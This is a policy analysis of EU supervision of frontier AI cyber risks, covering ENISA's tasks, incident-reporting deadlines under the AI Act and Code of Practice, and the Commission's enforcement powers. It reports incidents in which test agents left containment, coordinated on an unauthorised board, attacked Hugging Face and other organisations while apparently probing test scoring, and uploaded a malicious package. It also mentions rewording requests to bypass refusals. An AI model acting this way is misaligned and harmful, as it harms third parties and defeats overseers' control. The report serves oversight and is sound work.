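In one recommendation, ENISA suggests EU-wide benchmarks to measure how dangerous advanced models are. These would include standard tests on simulated networks, measures of how exploitable flaws are, and simulations of attacks that combine several flaws. The AI Office could use them to compare models from different providers, which it can't do with a list of repaired bugs.

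### ENISA's tasks under the Action Plan

The Action Plan concentrates ENISA's work on defence. The blueprint for structured access, a non-binding guidance document, will cover:

- which organisations should qualify, such as public authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers
- the security conditions that they must meet
- how providers can tell the EU early about planned access programmes
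- what the EU should do if a provider or a foreign government withdraws access

The contingency measures address a real weakness, since the US government had cut off access to Mythos 5 only weeks before the Commission published the plan. The Commission will also explore buying access jointly with member states. Early notice from providers may be the most useful part of the plan for supervision, because it could alert the EU to a dangerous model before anyone in Europe uses it.

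The secure testing platform will let organisations test models on simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, without endangering real ones. A power company could check, for example, whether a model that detects intrusions mistakenly shuts down healthy equipment. ENISA will control access with the Joint Research Centre, and will combine the results.

The platform will not provide the models, however. Participants bring their own access keys and tools, pay their own costs and choose their own methods. A company without access to Mythos can't test it there. The results will also be hard to compare, since one participant may test a model for an hour and another for a week. The European Commission states in the plan that the platform is not meant for checking compliance with the AI Act. A separate EU evaluation capacity, planned for 2027, is supposed to support those checks.

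ENISA also has to issue guidance on AI-powered threats and help speed up vulnerability handling. This includes preparing two services for many more reports: the European Union Vulnerability Database, which lists known flaws, and the reporting platform under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for software and connected devices. The Commission also wants EU-wide guidance on which flaws to fix first, because organisations can't install every update at once.

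ENISA will also run a campaign to support open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. It will match projects with sponsors, such as governments or manufacturers, which can lend maintainers skilled staff or AI tools. This addresses the problem at curl better than finding more flaws would.

| Task | Deadline | Known progress |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for structured access | End of 2026 | Still described as future work on 24 November |
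| Secure testing platform | End of 2026 | Under construction in September; still described as future work on 24 November |
| First open-source campaign | End of 2026 | Launch not confirmed |
| Guidance on AI-powered threats | From the third quarter of 2026 | First recommendations in ENISA's July paper |
| Better handling of vulnerabilities | From the third quarter of 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act reporting platform in operation since 11 September |

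**None of the three end-2026 deadlines had verifiably been met by late November.** The best evidence is the European Commission's page on the plan, last updated on 24 November, which still describes the blueprint and the platform in the future tense. This is weak evidence of delay, because the Commission may have changed a detail without revising the July text, and it still had five weeks to meet the deadlines. The review of 27 projects resembles the planned open-source campaign, but OpenAI does not describe it as part of one.

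### What attack reports show that model tests miss

Model tests show what a model can do in a laboratory. To learn how attackers actually use AI, the EU depends on reports that two laws require from the organisations they attack and the manufacturers whose products they exploit.

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe incidents and any actively exploited vulnerability in their products. Article 14 gives them 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller notification. The reports go to a national response team and ENISA through the Single Reporting Platform. Once a fix exists, the vulnerability is added to the EU's public database if the manufacturer agrees, according to Help Net Security.

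The NIS2 Directive covers organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, banking and health. Article 23 sets the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines for reporting significant incidents, but the reports go to national authorities or response teams. ENISA receives anonymised summaries from each country every three months. It can spot trends in NIS2 incidents, but usually only after a delay and without knowing which organisations were involved.

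Neither law requires the reporting organisation to establish whether the attacker used AI, so analysts have to infer it from patterns across many reports. If attackers exploit a new flaw at dozens of companies within an hour of its publication, or one intruder tries hundreds of different routes faster than a person could type, AI is a plausible explanation. Ordinary automated scripts can produce some of the same patterns, so analysts also need logs that show whether the attacker adapted to each obstacle.

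The Commission detected an attack on its own systems on 22 October and took several applications offline. Regnier later called it an "AI generated cyber campaign" that used a publicly available tool, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). It was the first cyberattack using an AI tool that the EU had reported, and some digital tools were still offline almost a month later, according to the Associated Press's *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026).

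Politico reported that CERT-EU had detected that the attackers were using ARTEX, an AI-powered framework designed to test a network's defences by trying to break in. CERT-EU had publicly warned about ARTEX in early November, after seeing similar activity against other EU bodies. The original version disappeared from its public repository in October after reports of misuse, but copies are still available.

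ENISA could not have learned any of this by testing Mythos 5, because a test of one restricted model cannot show which free tools criminals have adopted or how much a tool like ARTEX helps someone using a weaker model. The information about the October attack did not depend on either reporting law, because EU institutions report incidents to CERT-EU under their own regulation. ENISA therefore needs CERT-EU's findings as well as reports from companies and member states.

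However, incident reports rarely identify the model used in an attack. Regnier did not name the tool, and the public does not know which model it ran on. Without that information, the AI Office can't tell which provider to question. A provider's records might link an account to the attack, but no provider would have such records if the attackers ran a downloaded model on their own computers.

The reporting system could also become overloaded. National authorities are already receiving more reports because more organisations have to file them, and ENISA warns that AI may cause many serious incidents at once. Organisations covered by NIS2 share little information with one another, scoring 26.3 out of 100 on this in ENISA's 2026 index. ENISA is still working out how to include AI in its overall threat assessment, so its current rating of "substantial" does not reflect AI's effects.

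### How a finding would reach the AI Office

ENISA has no reason to send the AI Office most of what it finds with these models. A flaw in Vulnerability-Lookup concerns its maintainers, and incident reports mainly help other organisations defend themselves. The AI Office needs to know when ENISA learns something about the model itself. ENISA might discover that simply rewording a request gets past the model's refusals, or that an agent checking hospital software has started attacking a computer outside the test.

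The AI Act does not give ENISA a formal way to raise such an alarm, because only the scientific panel can send a qualified alert. ENISA's seat on the Advisory Forum is of little use in an emergency, since the forum rarely meets. ENISA's July paper describes how providers report to the AI Office, but not how ENISA would pass on its own findings. The Action Plan's section on the testing platform gives ENISA the job of combining the results, but does not require it to send worrying ones to the AI Office.

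ENISA could write to the AI Office, and nothing in the AI Act prevents it. It could also inform the scientific panel, which could decide whether to issue an alert. The main obstacle may be ENISA's agreements with the developers, whose unpublished terms could restrict what ENISA may share. The Commission and ENISA should settle what can be shared before the next test, because negotiating permission after an alarming result would cause delay and give the developer a say in what its supervisor learns.

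To be useful, ENISA's report would have to let someone else repeat the test. It should include the exact model version, the active safeguards, the model's instructions and tools, and a full record of its actions. It should also cover the runs in which nothing went wrong. If an agent left the test network in 3 of 40 runs, the AI Office would need all 40 records to see what was different about those three.

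The AI Office would probably start by comparing the finding with the provider's Model Report. If the provider had claimed that its safeguards reliably block such attacks, the office could ask it to explain the specific contradiction with ENISA's records. The Commission could then formally demand documents, evaluate the model itself and, if the risk proved serious, require the provider to reduce it or restrict the model in the EU.

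ENISA's result alone would be a weak basis for a penalty. The provider could object that ENISA used unusual settings, an older version or too few attempts, so the Commission would want to repeat the test under its own powers. If ENISA had found a method that attackers could use immediately, it could warn the national response teams the same day to help potential victims, without waiting for the Commission's test.

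## Following a model after release and learning of serious incidents

A test by ENISA or a provider shows how a model behaved on one day with one set of tools. After release, customers connect the model to new software, attackers look for ways around its safeguards, and the provider may train it further. The Code of Practice therefore commits providers to monitor a model until they retire it, and the AI Act obliges them to report serious incidents. Both duties depend on the provider noticing that something has gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked another company, but by then the attack had been over for a week.

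### What the provider has to watch

Under the Code, as drafted by Samwald and colleagues, a provider must monitor its model to determine whether the risks may have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. The provider gathers information about what the model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has. If the provider also runs products built on the model, such as a chat service, it must monitor the model there too.

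The Code lists 11 example methods, which providers must consider but don't have to adopt. A provider can collect user feedback, open an anonymous reporting channel or pay people who find faults. It can search public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of misuse. It can analyse records of the model's inputs and outputs while protecting users' privacy, and read the model reasoning that it hides from customers.

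How much a provider can see depends on how it distributes the model. If customers use the model on the provider's servers, the provider may notice that one account has requested 40 small pieces of the same intrusion tool. If customers download the model, the provider has to rely on outside evidence, such as malware that someone else has found.

Most of these methods are designed to catch problems among customers and the public, whereas the incidents of summer 2026 began in the developers' own tests. The Code covers incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, including development, but defines post-market monitoring as starting at release. A provider could therefore detect customer misuse well and still fail to watch its own test agents closely.

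The Code also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models on the market, to the models' written reasoning and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. Models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer" are exempt. Evaluators who follow the provider's disclosure procedure can publish their findings, and the provider can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

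ENISA could try to use this commitment to get a version of Mythos with fewer safeguards, instead of relying only on a private agreement. Anthropic has signed the Code, and ENISA appears to meet the Code's definition of independence. But the provider sets the selection criteria, and Anthropic could argue that a restricted model is not on the EU market.

### When a Model Report needs an update

A provider must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that events have materially undermined its case for the model's safety. For example, the provider may have given the model new tools or more computing power, customers may have started using it in a new way, or researchers may have developed a better test. Serious incidents also count, as do near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but didn't.

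The incident can involve another company's model if the two models are similar. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, developers of similar models had reason to check their own Model Reports. For example, if a report relied on the claim that test agents could not reach outside computers, the provider should have checked whether it could still safely assume this.

The Code gives providers "a reasonable amount of time" to make an update after an incident, with no fixed deadline. The regular six-month update only partly makes up for this, because a provider can skip it if it will release a more capable model within a month. The new model will have its own report, but many customers may keep using the old model.

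### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
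- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Breaking into a computer network is not on the list. A security team would treat the theft of a company's confidential source code as serious, but under the Act it counts only if it leads to one of the four harms. The theft might lead to one if the intruder also took personal data, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, or if the damage was very costly.

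The Code seems to go further, because it sets a separate deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach". But its glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own terms, so on a strict reading the deadline applies only to breaches that also cause one of the four harms. The Code can also be read more broadly, as making any serious breach reportable. This fits the Code's purpose better, and signatories are meant to interpret the Code by its purpose. The Commission would still find it hard to fine a provider for failing to report a breach that falls outside the Act's definition.

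The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents in September 2025, but the draft covers high-risk AI systems, not the separate duty for systemic-risk models. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open.

### Deadlines and the contents of each report

Under the Code, the deadline for the initial report depends on the harm:

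| Harm to which the model contributed | Initial report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights and cyberattacks | Within 5 days |
| Death of a person | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | Within 15 days |

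The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, however long ago the harm occurred. The Code requires a report even if the provider only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm. The Code refers to days here and to business days elsewhere, so weekends presumably count. It allows later reports only in exceptional circumstances.

The initial report goes to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. It must contain, as far as the provider knows:

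- when the incident started and ended
- what harm it caused and to whom
- the chain of events that led to it
- which model was involved
- what material exists that shows the model's role
- what the provider has done or plans to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

If the provider doesn't yet know something on this list, it has to record the gap. Until the incident is resolved, it sends an updated report at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days after that. By then the provider must have added a root cause analysis, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. It must also describe related patterns from its monitoring, such as a series of near misses.

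The AI Office may therefore have to wait months for the inputs and outputs, which are the most useful evidence, unless the provider supplies them early or the office asks for them. An incident counts as resolved once the provider has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The provider initially judges when that has happened, so it has some control over when the final report is due.

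The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the template has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. An official who receives several updates on overlapping incidents will need to track each report's stage separately.

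Both the Commission and the Code state that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make companies more willing to report, although it doesn't stop the Commission from investigating what a report reveals. Signatories must keep their incident records for at least five years. Article 55 requires companies that haven't signed the Code, such as Meta, to report "without undue delay" but doesn't set a number of days.

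High-risk AI systems have their own reporting rules under Article 73 of the AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Their providers must report serious incidents to national authorities within 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm. Providers also may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes until they have told the authorities. The Code's commitment on incidents has no such ban, so a developer could retrain a misbehaving model or rebuild its test environment before anyone outside the company has examined the original. The AI Office should ask for preserved copies of the original model and test environment as soon as it learns of an incident.

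### The incidents of summer 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them. This timeline comes from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August.

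METR, which investigated independently, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. The agents were supposed to be working in isolation. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 30 July. Bloomberg reports that Claude models had gained access to the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and the misconfigured tests dated back to April. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and it ran on 15 systems. The Next Web says the package was disclosed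 in September, but Anadolu Agency reported it in July.

On 31 July, a Commission official quoted by The Indian Express said that the companies would add to their early briefings and that the Commission might follow up "more formally". Neither the Commission nor the companies have published the dates of those briefings, so outsiders can't check whether the companies met the Code's deadlines. The briefings also may not have included all the information required in an initial report.

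### Working out the deadline for Hugging Face

The answer depends on which type of harm applies and when the clock started. These are the dates by which OpenAI would have had to report under different assumptions:

| Start of the clock | Critical infrastructure (2 days) | Cybersecurity breach (5 days) | Rights or property (15 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July: the attack ends | 15 July | 18 July | 28 July |
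| 16 July: Hugging Face discloses it | 18 July | 21 July | 31 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI discovers its role | 22 July | **25 July** | 4 August |

OpenAI's report to the AI Office was probably due by 25 July. The attack was a cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had "likely" carried it out. That finding was enough to start the reporting period because the Code requires only a reasonable suspicion. A report on 25 July would have reached the AI Office 14 days after the attack began.

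The two-day deadline probably doesn't apply because there is no public evidence that the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, although many developers depend on Hugging Face. The 15-day deadline could apply if the agents infringed data protection rules or caused serious damage to property. In that case, the report would have been due on 4 August, two days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

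An earlier start would require evidence that someone at OpenAI already knew or had good reason to suspect that the agents were involved. Internal messages and security alerts from 11 to 20 July could show this. If an engineer had connected the agents to Hugging Face's public statement on 16 July, the Commission could argue that the report was due on 21 July. The Code doesn't specify whose knowledge within a company counts, so OpenAI could reply that one engineer's suspicion did not yet count as the company's knowledge.

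If OpenAI submitted its initial report on 25 July, an intermediate report would have been due by 22 August and another by 19 September if the incident was still unresolved. If OpenAI had resolved the incident on 26 August, the final report would have been due by 25 October.

Anthropic's example shows that a company can meet the reporting deadlines even if it is slow to detect incidents. If a model broke into an organisation in April and Anthropic discovered this in late July, a report five days later would have been on time. The Commission would have a better case under the separate duty to keep track of incidents, since a provider can hardly keep track of attacks that it fails to notice for three months. The strength of that case depends on when Anthropic first knew of each breach.

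### Why an attack on another company fits the rules poorly

Even if the Act covers laboratory tests, the Hugging Face attack may not have been a serious incident under Article 3(49), although Bastians and Herbosch think it was. A similar attack could easily fall outside the definition. If an agent broke into a company, read its technical documents and left without damaging anything, the company might lose no property or personal data, yet the developer would have lost control of a model that can defeat real defences.

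The reporting rules are based on harm to the victim, but a supervisor of frontier models also needs to know how the model behaved. If Hugging Face's defences had stopped all 700 agents, the attack would have been a near miss. OpenAI would not have had to report it separately, though it would still have had to consider whether to update its Model Report. The agents' behaviour would have been just as worrying, because only Hugging Face's security would have stopped them.

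Hugging Face also couldn't tell whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI didn't connect its own records with the attack until 20 July. The Code's commitment on incidents requires the developer to inform the authorities, but not the victim. The victim needs the information most urgently, to find out what the intruder reached and to block its access.

A faster exchange would not require changing the law. When a company publicly reports an unexplained, highly automated attack, the AI Office could ask every developer with capable agents to check its records within a day for the affected addresses. If it had done so on 16 July, OpenAI's agents might have been identified several days earlier.

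### Other ways for the AI Office to find out

Companies that build products on someone else's model (downstream providers) can complain directly to the Commission. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) went online on 31 July, two days before enforcement began. Under Article 89, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a complaint must give the model provider's contact point, describe the facts, identify the rules that the provider allegedly broke and explain why. That is a lot to ask of a small firm. If its booking assistant started scanning other companies' servers, the firm could see what the assistant did, but it probably couldn't tell whether the model provider had assessed the risk properly.

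The Code makes reporting easier for such a firm, because signatories commit to telling customers and other third parties about any available channels for reporting incidents to the signatory or to the authorities. If its product counts as a high-risk system, the firm must also report serious incidents to its national authority, which must notify the Commission immediately.

Anyone else who believes that a company has broken the Act, including the victim of an attack, can complain to a national market surveillance authority under *Article 85*. Hugging Face could use the Commission's own channel only if it had built an AI system on the model concerned. Otherwise its formal complaint would go to a national authority, which could ask the Commission to act. In practice, a victim can also contact the AI Office, and after a serious attack it should do so without waiting for a formal procedure.

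Whistleblowers matter most for incidents that nobody outside the company has noticed. An engineer may know, for example, that an agent left its test environment, or that a manager decided not to classify the event as serious. The AI Office has had its own confidential channel for such reports since November 2025. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the whistleblower protections of Directive (EU) 2019/1937 to people who report infringements of the Act. But an engineer in San Francisco may struggle to enforce those protections against an American employer.

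The Code gives staff some additional support. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year, acting on internal reports, and not retaliating against anyone who reasonably believes the information they give the authorities is true. Because these are only examples, they are weaker than a firm promise. An assessor can ask how many internal reports about test agents the company received last year and what it did about them. If a large developer received none, its staff may not know about the channel or may not trust it.

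The scientific panel can send a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic-risk status, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*. After informing the AI Board, the Commission may use its powers, but it doesn't have to. An alert is useful when several minor findings suggest the same problem. If three research groups find that rewording a request gets past a model's refusals, each group may have no reportable incident, but the panel can combine their results.

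The press has already been an important informal source. Journalists can speak to victims and former employees, and they can write about an event without first deciding whether it meets a legal definition. But they tend to report incidents that are dramatic or involve well-known companies, so a quiet intrusion at a small firm may never appear in the news.

### What the Commission still didn't know in November

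In November 2026 Commissioner Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office. But the Commission still had no overall view, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. She said that other companies had also had incidents, that developers sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions.

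Her account was consistent with what she said in October, when, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, she described several incidents in which developers could not control their own services. Commission officials said in July that they had heard about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's first disclosed breaches before the public did, so the cases from the press were presumably other incidents.

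When the press reports an incident before the company does, the company hasn't necessarily broken the rules. It may not have noticed the incident, may have decided it wasn't serious enough to report, or may still have had time to report it when the article appeared. Each explanation calls for a different response. A company that missed an attack needs better monitoring, while one that noticed it and didn't report it may have broken the law.

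The number of incidents a developer reports is a poor measure of safety. A developer that has 20 incidents and detects 5 looks safer by this measure than one that has 10 and detects them all. The AI Office would punish good monitoring if it put more pressure on the second developer for reporting more incidents.

Comparing independent sources would give the AI Office a rough idea of how many incidents it's missing. Suppose developers report 12 incidents in a year, and victims and journalists reveal 8, including 4 that developers also reported. Developers then reported half of the incidents that outsiders revealed. If they reported the same share of all incidents, there were about 24 in total, and 8 of them appear in neither list. The true number could well be higher, because both developers and outsiders are more likely to notice large, conspicuous attacks than stealthy ones.

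A more direct check is to test the developer's monitoring. With the developer's agreement, an independent team could stage harmless breakouts, in which a test agent contacts an outside computer that the team controls, and measure how long the developer takes to notice. If the developer detects 6 of 10 staged breakouts, its true detection rate could plausibly be between about 26 and 88 per cent, so the team would need to stage many more for a precise figure. But even ten would show whether the developer notices within minutes or, as in July, only after a week.

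## Compelling a developer: information requests, evaluations, restrictions and fines

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has let the Commission demand documents, test a model itself, have the model restricted or withdrawn in the EU, and fine the provider, so it no longer has to rely on what developers choose to report. Virkkunen said in June that information requests and, where necessary, access to models "will become mandatory" from August, Agence Europe reported. By early December the Commission had sent several rounds of questions, but there was no public sign that it had used any of the stronger powers.

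| Power | When the Commission can use it | What the provider can contest | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | It needs documents or answers to assess compliance | Whether the information is necessary; the deadline | A fine |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk | The reasons, the depth of access, the experts' independence | A fine |
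| Measures (Article 93) | They are "necessary and appropriate"; some require an evaluation first | The evidence; whether a milder measure would do | A fine |
| Fine (Article 101) | The provider broke the rules or refused a request, intentionally or negligently | The facts, the fault and the amount | Enforcement of the debt in the member states |

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines. The Commission invited comments on a draft between 12 March and 9 April, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), and adopted the final text on 20 July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), it entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers began.

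### Requests for information

The Commission can ask a provider for the documents the Act requires the provider to draw up, and for any other information needed to assess compliance. The Commission does not need to suspect a breach first. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider beforehand. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a request if the panel needs the information for its own work.

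A provider can let its lawyers answer, but it remains responsible for what they write. It can also object that the Commission doesn't need certain information. For example, an official investigating how an agent left its test environment can easily justify asking for network settings and security alerts, but not for advertising contracts. In competition cases, EU courts have held that a company must supply facts and existing documents but need not admit to breaking the law. They would probably apply the same principle here.

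Stan points out that the Commission can fine a provider just for refusing to answer. However, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can be fined for giving false or misleading answers to a "simple" request, but not for ignoring it, and the Commission has to adopt a formal decision to compel a reply. The AI Act makes no such distinction, but a provider that ignored a letter with this title could argue that it had no clear warning. The Commission could avoid the dispute by repeating the request in a formal decision.

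Because incomplete and misleading answers also carry fines, the Commission does better to ask for facts that the AI Office can check later, such as how many test agents contacted an outside computer between January and September, and on what date the company discovered each case. If a victim's logs then reveal a case that the company left out, the Commission has evidence of an incomplete answer, regardless of what it can prove about the incident itself. A request such as "Describe your approach to containment" is less useful because the company can answer it with a few pages of policy that nobody can prove wrong.

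### Evaluations

The AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether the provider complies if the answers to an information request are not enough. It can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate a danger at EU level, particularly after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page requires a prior information request only for compliance checks, so the AI Office can start investigating a systemic risk without one. It must consult the AI Board in either case but doesn't need the Board's consent.

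To get access, the Commission adopts a decision that states its reasons, the technical means and the deadline. The implementing regulation lets it request much more than a customer could get, including the source code, the weights, the computers that run the model, and every level of access the provider's employees have. It can also inspect and change the state of the system while the model is working. For example, testers could pause an agent halfway through a task, tell it that nobody is watching, and see whether it behaves differently.

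The provider must not impose technical or other limits that "materially impede" the evaluation. This rule addresses the main weakness of ENISA's voluntary access, which is that the developer decides which version the agency gets. The decision can also set minimum testing speeds. If testers need 20,000 runs and the provider allows only 500 a day, the work takes 40 days, and the provider may have replaced the model by then.

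The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity. Otherwise the provider could read the test questions and train its next version to pass them. Without logs, however, the provider can't check a result that it disputes, so the AI Office should keep complete records of its own.

Outside experts can carry out an evaluation for the Commission, which can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. When judging their independence, the Commission has to consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation doesn't automatically disqualify experts with such contracts. This is sensible, since many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them,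 and a strict ban could leave very few qualified testers.

A provider can object to an expert in writing, and the Commission can end the appointment if the provider clearly proves that the expert doesn't qualify. The provider can also challenge the access decision before the EU's General Court. The challenge does not suspend the decision unless the court orders a suspension, so a provider that withholds access while waiting for a judgment risks a fine.

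### Restrictions, withdrawal and commitments

The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists what the Commission may "request" a provider to do:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU
- reduce a systemic risk, if a Commission evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern"
- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it

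The word "request" sounds optional, but a provider that fails to comply faces a fine.

The list oddly omits Article 55, which contains the security duties for systemic-risk models. If a provider protects its model's weights badly, the Commission can fine it for breaching Article 55, but seems to need an evaluation before ordering better protection. Under the Act, withdrawing the model from the market requires no evaluation and only has to be "necessary and appropriate".

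If the Commission ordered a withdrawal without testing the model, the provider would surely argue that lawmakers cannot have meant a ban to be easier to order than a repair, and that a milder step, such as disabling the model's hacking tools for EU customers, would have been enough. It is therefore safer for the Commission to base any restriction on an evaluation, even where the text doesn't strictly require one.

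A restriction works best if customers use the model on the provider's servers, because the provider can then cut off EU accounts within hours. For a downloadable model, the provider can only stop new downloads.

A provider of a systemic-risk model can offer commitments during a structured dialogue. For example, a provider whose agents had escaped might commit to running hacking tests only on machines without an internet connection, and to letting an outside auditor inspect them every three months. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. It can reopen the case if the provider breaks them, if the provider's information turns out to have been false, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

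The implementing regulation adds interim measures for emergencies. Before it opens proceedings, the Commission may order a provider to keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight shows an infringement. If a released model started breaking into hospital computer systems, for example, the Commission could act without waiting for a full evaluation.

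The Commission's power to order interim measures is open to legal challenge. Articles 91 to 93 don't mention such measures, and an implementing regulation can only fill in the details of a law, not add new powers to it. The Commission can argue that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model and that the regulation only sets out how to do so quickly. It is also unclear whether a developer could be fined for disobeying an interim measure, since Article 101 allows fines for disobeying measures requested "under Article 93". It would be safer for the Commission to base any emergency order on Article 93 as well.

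### The company's right to defend itself

Article 94 (reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page) gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. RGPD's *Article 94* page summarises them as the right to know about a procedure, present arguments and challenge the outcome. Under Article 18, an authority must state its exact grounds and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before it imposes a measure. In urgent cases it can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

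Proceedings that may end in a fine have more detailed rules:

1. **Opening.** The Commission opens proceedings against the provider. It can use its other powers before this point, so a provider may already have answered several requests.
2. **Preliminary findings.** The Commission tells the provider what it thinks the provider did wrong.
3. **Access to the file.** The provider can now ask to see the evidence.
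4. **Reply.** The provider has at least 21 days to respond in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence.
5. **Decision.** The Commission imposes a fine or closes the case. If a downstream provider's complaint started the case, the Commission must hear that firm before closing it.
6. **Court review.** The provider can challenge a fine before the EU courts.

The 50-page limit leaves room for nearly 40,000 words, because the regulation allows up to 4,700 characters a page. The 21-day deadline may be a bigger problem for the provider, because it cannot see the file until the preliminary findings arrive. The provider can ask for more time if it gives good reasons before the deadline.

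The provider always receives the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the whole file unredacted, and they may not tell their client what the redacted parts contain. These restrictions help protect a victim that supplies evidence, such as Hugging Face, whose server logs could reveal weaknesses it has not yet fixed. Internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board and the scientific panel stay confidential, although the Commission can disclose what it needs to prove an infringement. A provider might therefore see the results of a test but not the panel's doubts about how well the test worked.

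The Commission has five years from the day a breach ended to impose a fine. Any investigative step, even an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years after the breach ended. If a breach ended on 1 October 2026 and the Commission sent a request about it on 1 October 2029, it could impose a fine until 1 October 2034. Further requests could extend that to 1 October 2036 at the latest, not counting time the case spent in court.

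### Working out the fine

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The 3 per cent limit therefore applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3 per cent of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
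| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €5 billion | €150 million | €150 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

The maximum fine is therefore heaviest, relative to size, for small developers. The Commission can go well below the maximum, and must take into account how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, what is proportionate, and any commitments the provider made to the Commission or under a code of practice. Signing the Code may thus reduce a fine, though the Act doesn't set the size of the reduction.

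The maximum fine depends on turnover in "the preceding financial year", which in EU competition law means the year before the decision. If a fast-growing AI developer's turnover rises from €5 billion in one year to €20 billion in the next, delaying the decision by a year raises the maximum fine from €150 million to €600 million. A developer that belongs to a larger group may also dispute whose turnover counts, because Article 101 refers only to the provider.

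To impose a fine, the Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. If an agent escaped, the Commission could look for earlier warnings. If internal alerts had shown agents trying to reach outside computers and the provider had not tightened its tests, the Commission would have a good case for negligence. If the agent used a flaw that no expert could have anticipated, the case would be much weaker.

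The dates of the summer incidents also make fines harder to impose. Article 101 has applied only since 2 August 2026, but the attack on Hugging Face took place in July, and OpenAI's report on it was probably due by 25 July. EU law does not allow a penalty for conduct that carried none at the time. OpenAI's duties already applied in July, but it would have a strong argument against a fine for anything that was over by 2 August. A fine would be easier to defend for failures that continued after that date, such as an inadequate risk assessment that OpenAI never corrected, or for false answers to the requests the Commission sent in autumn.

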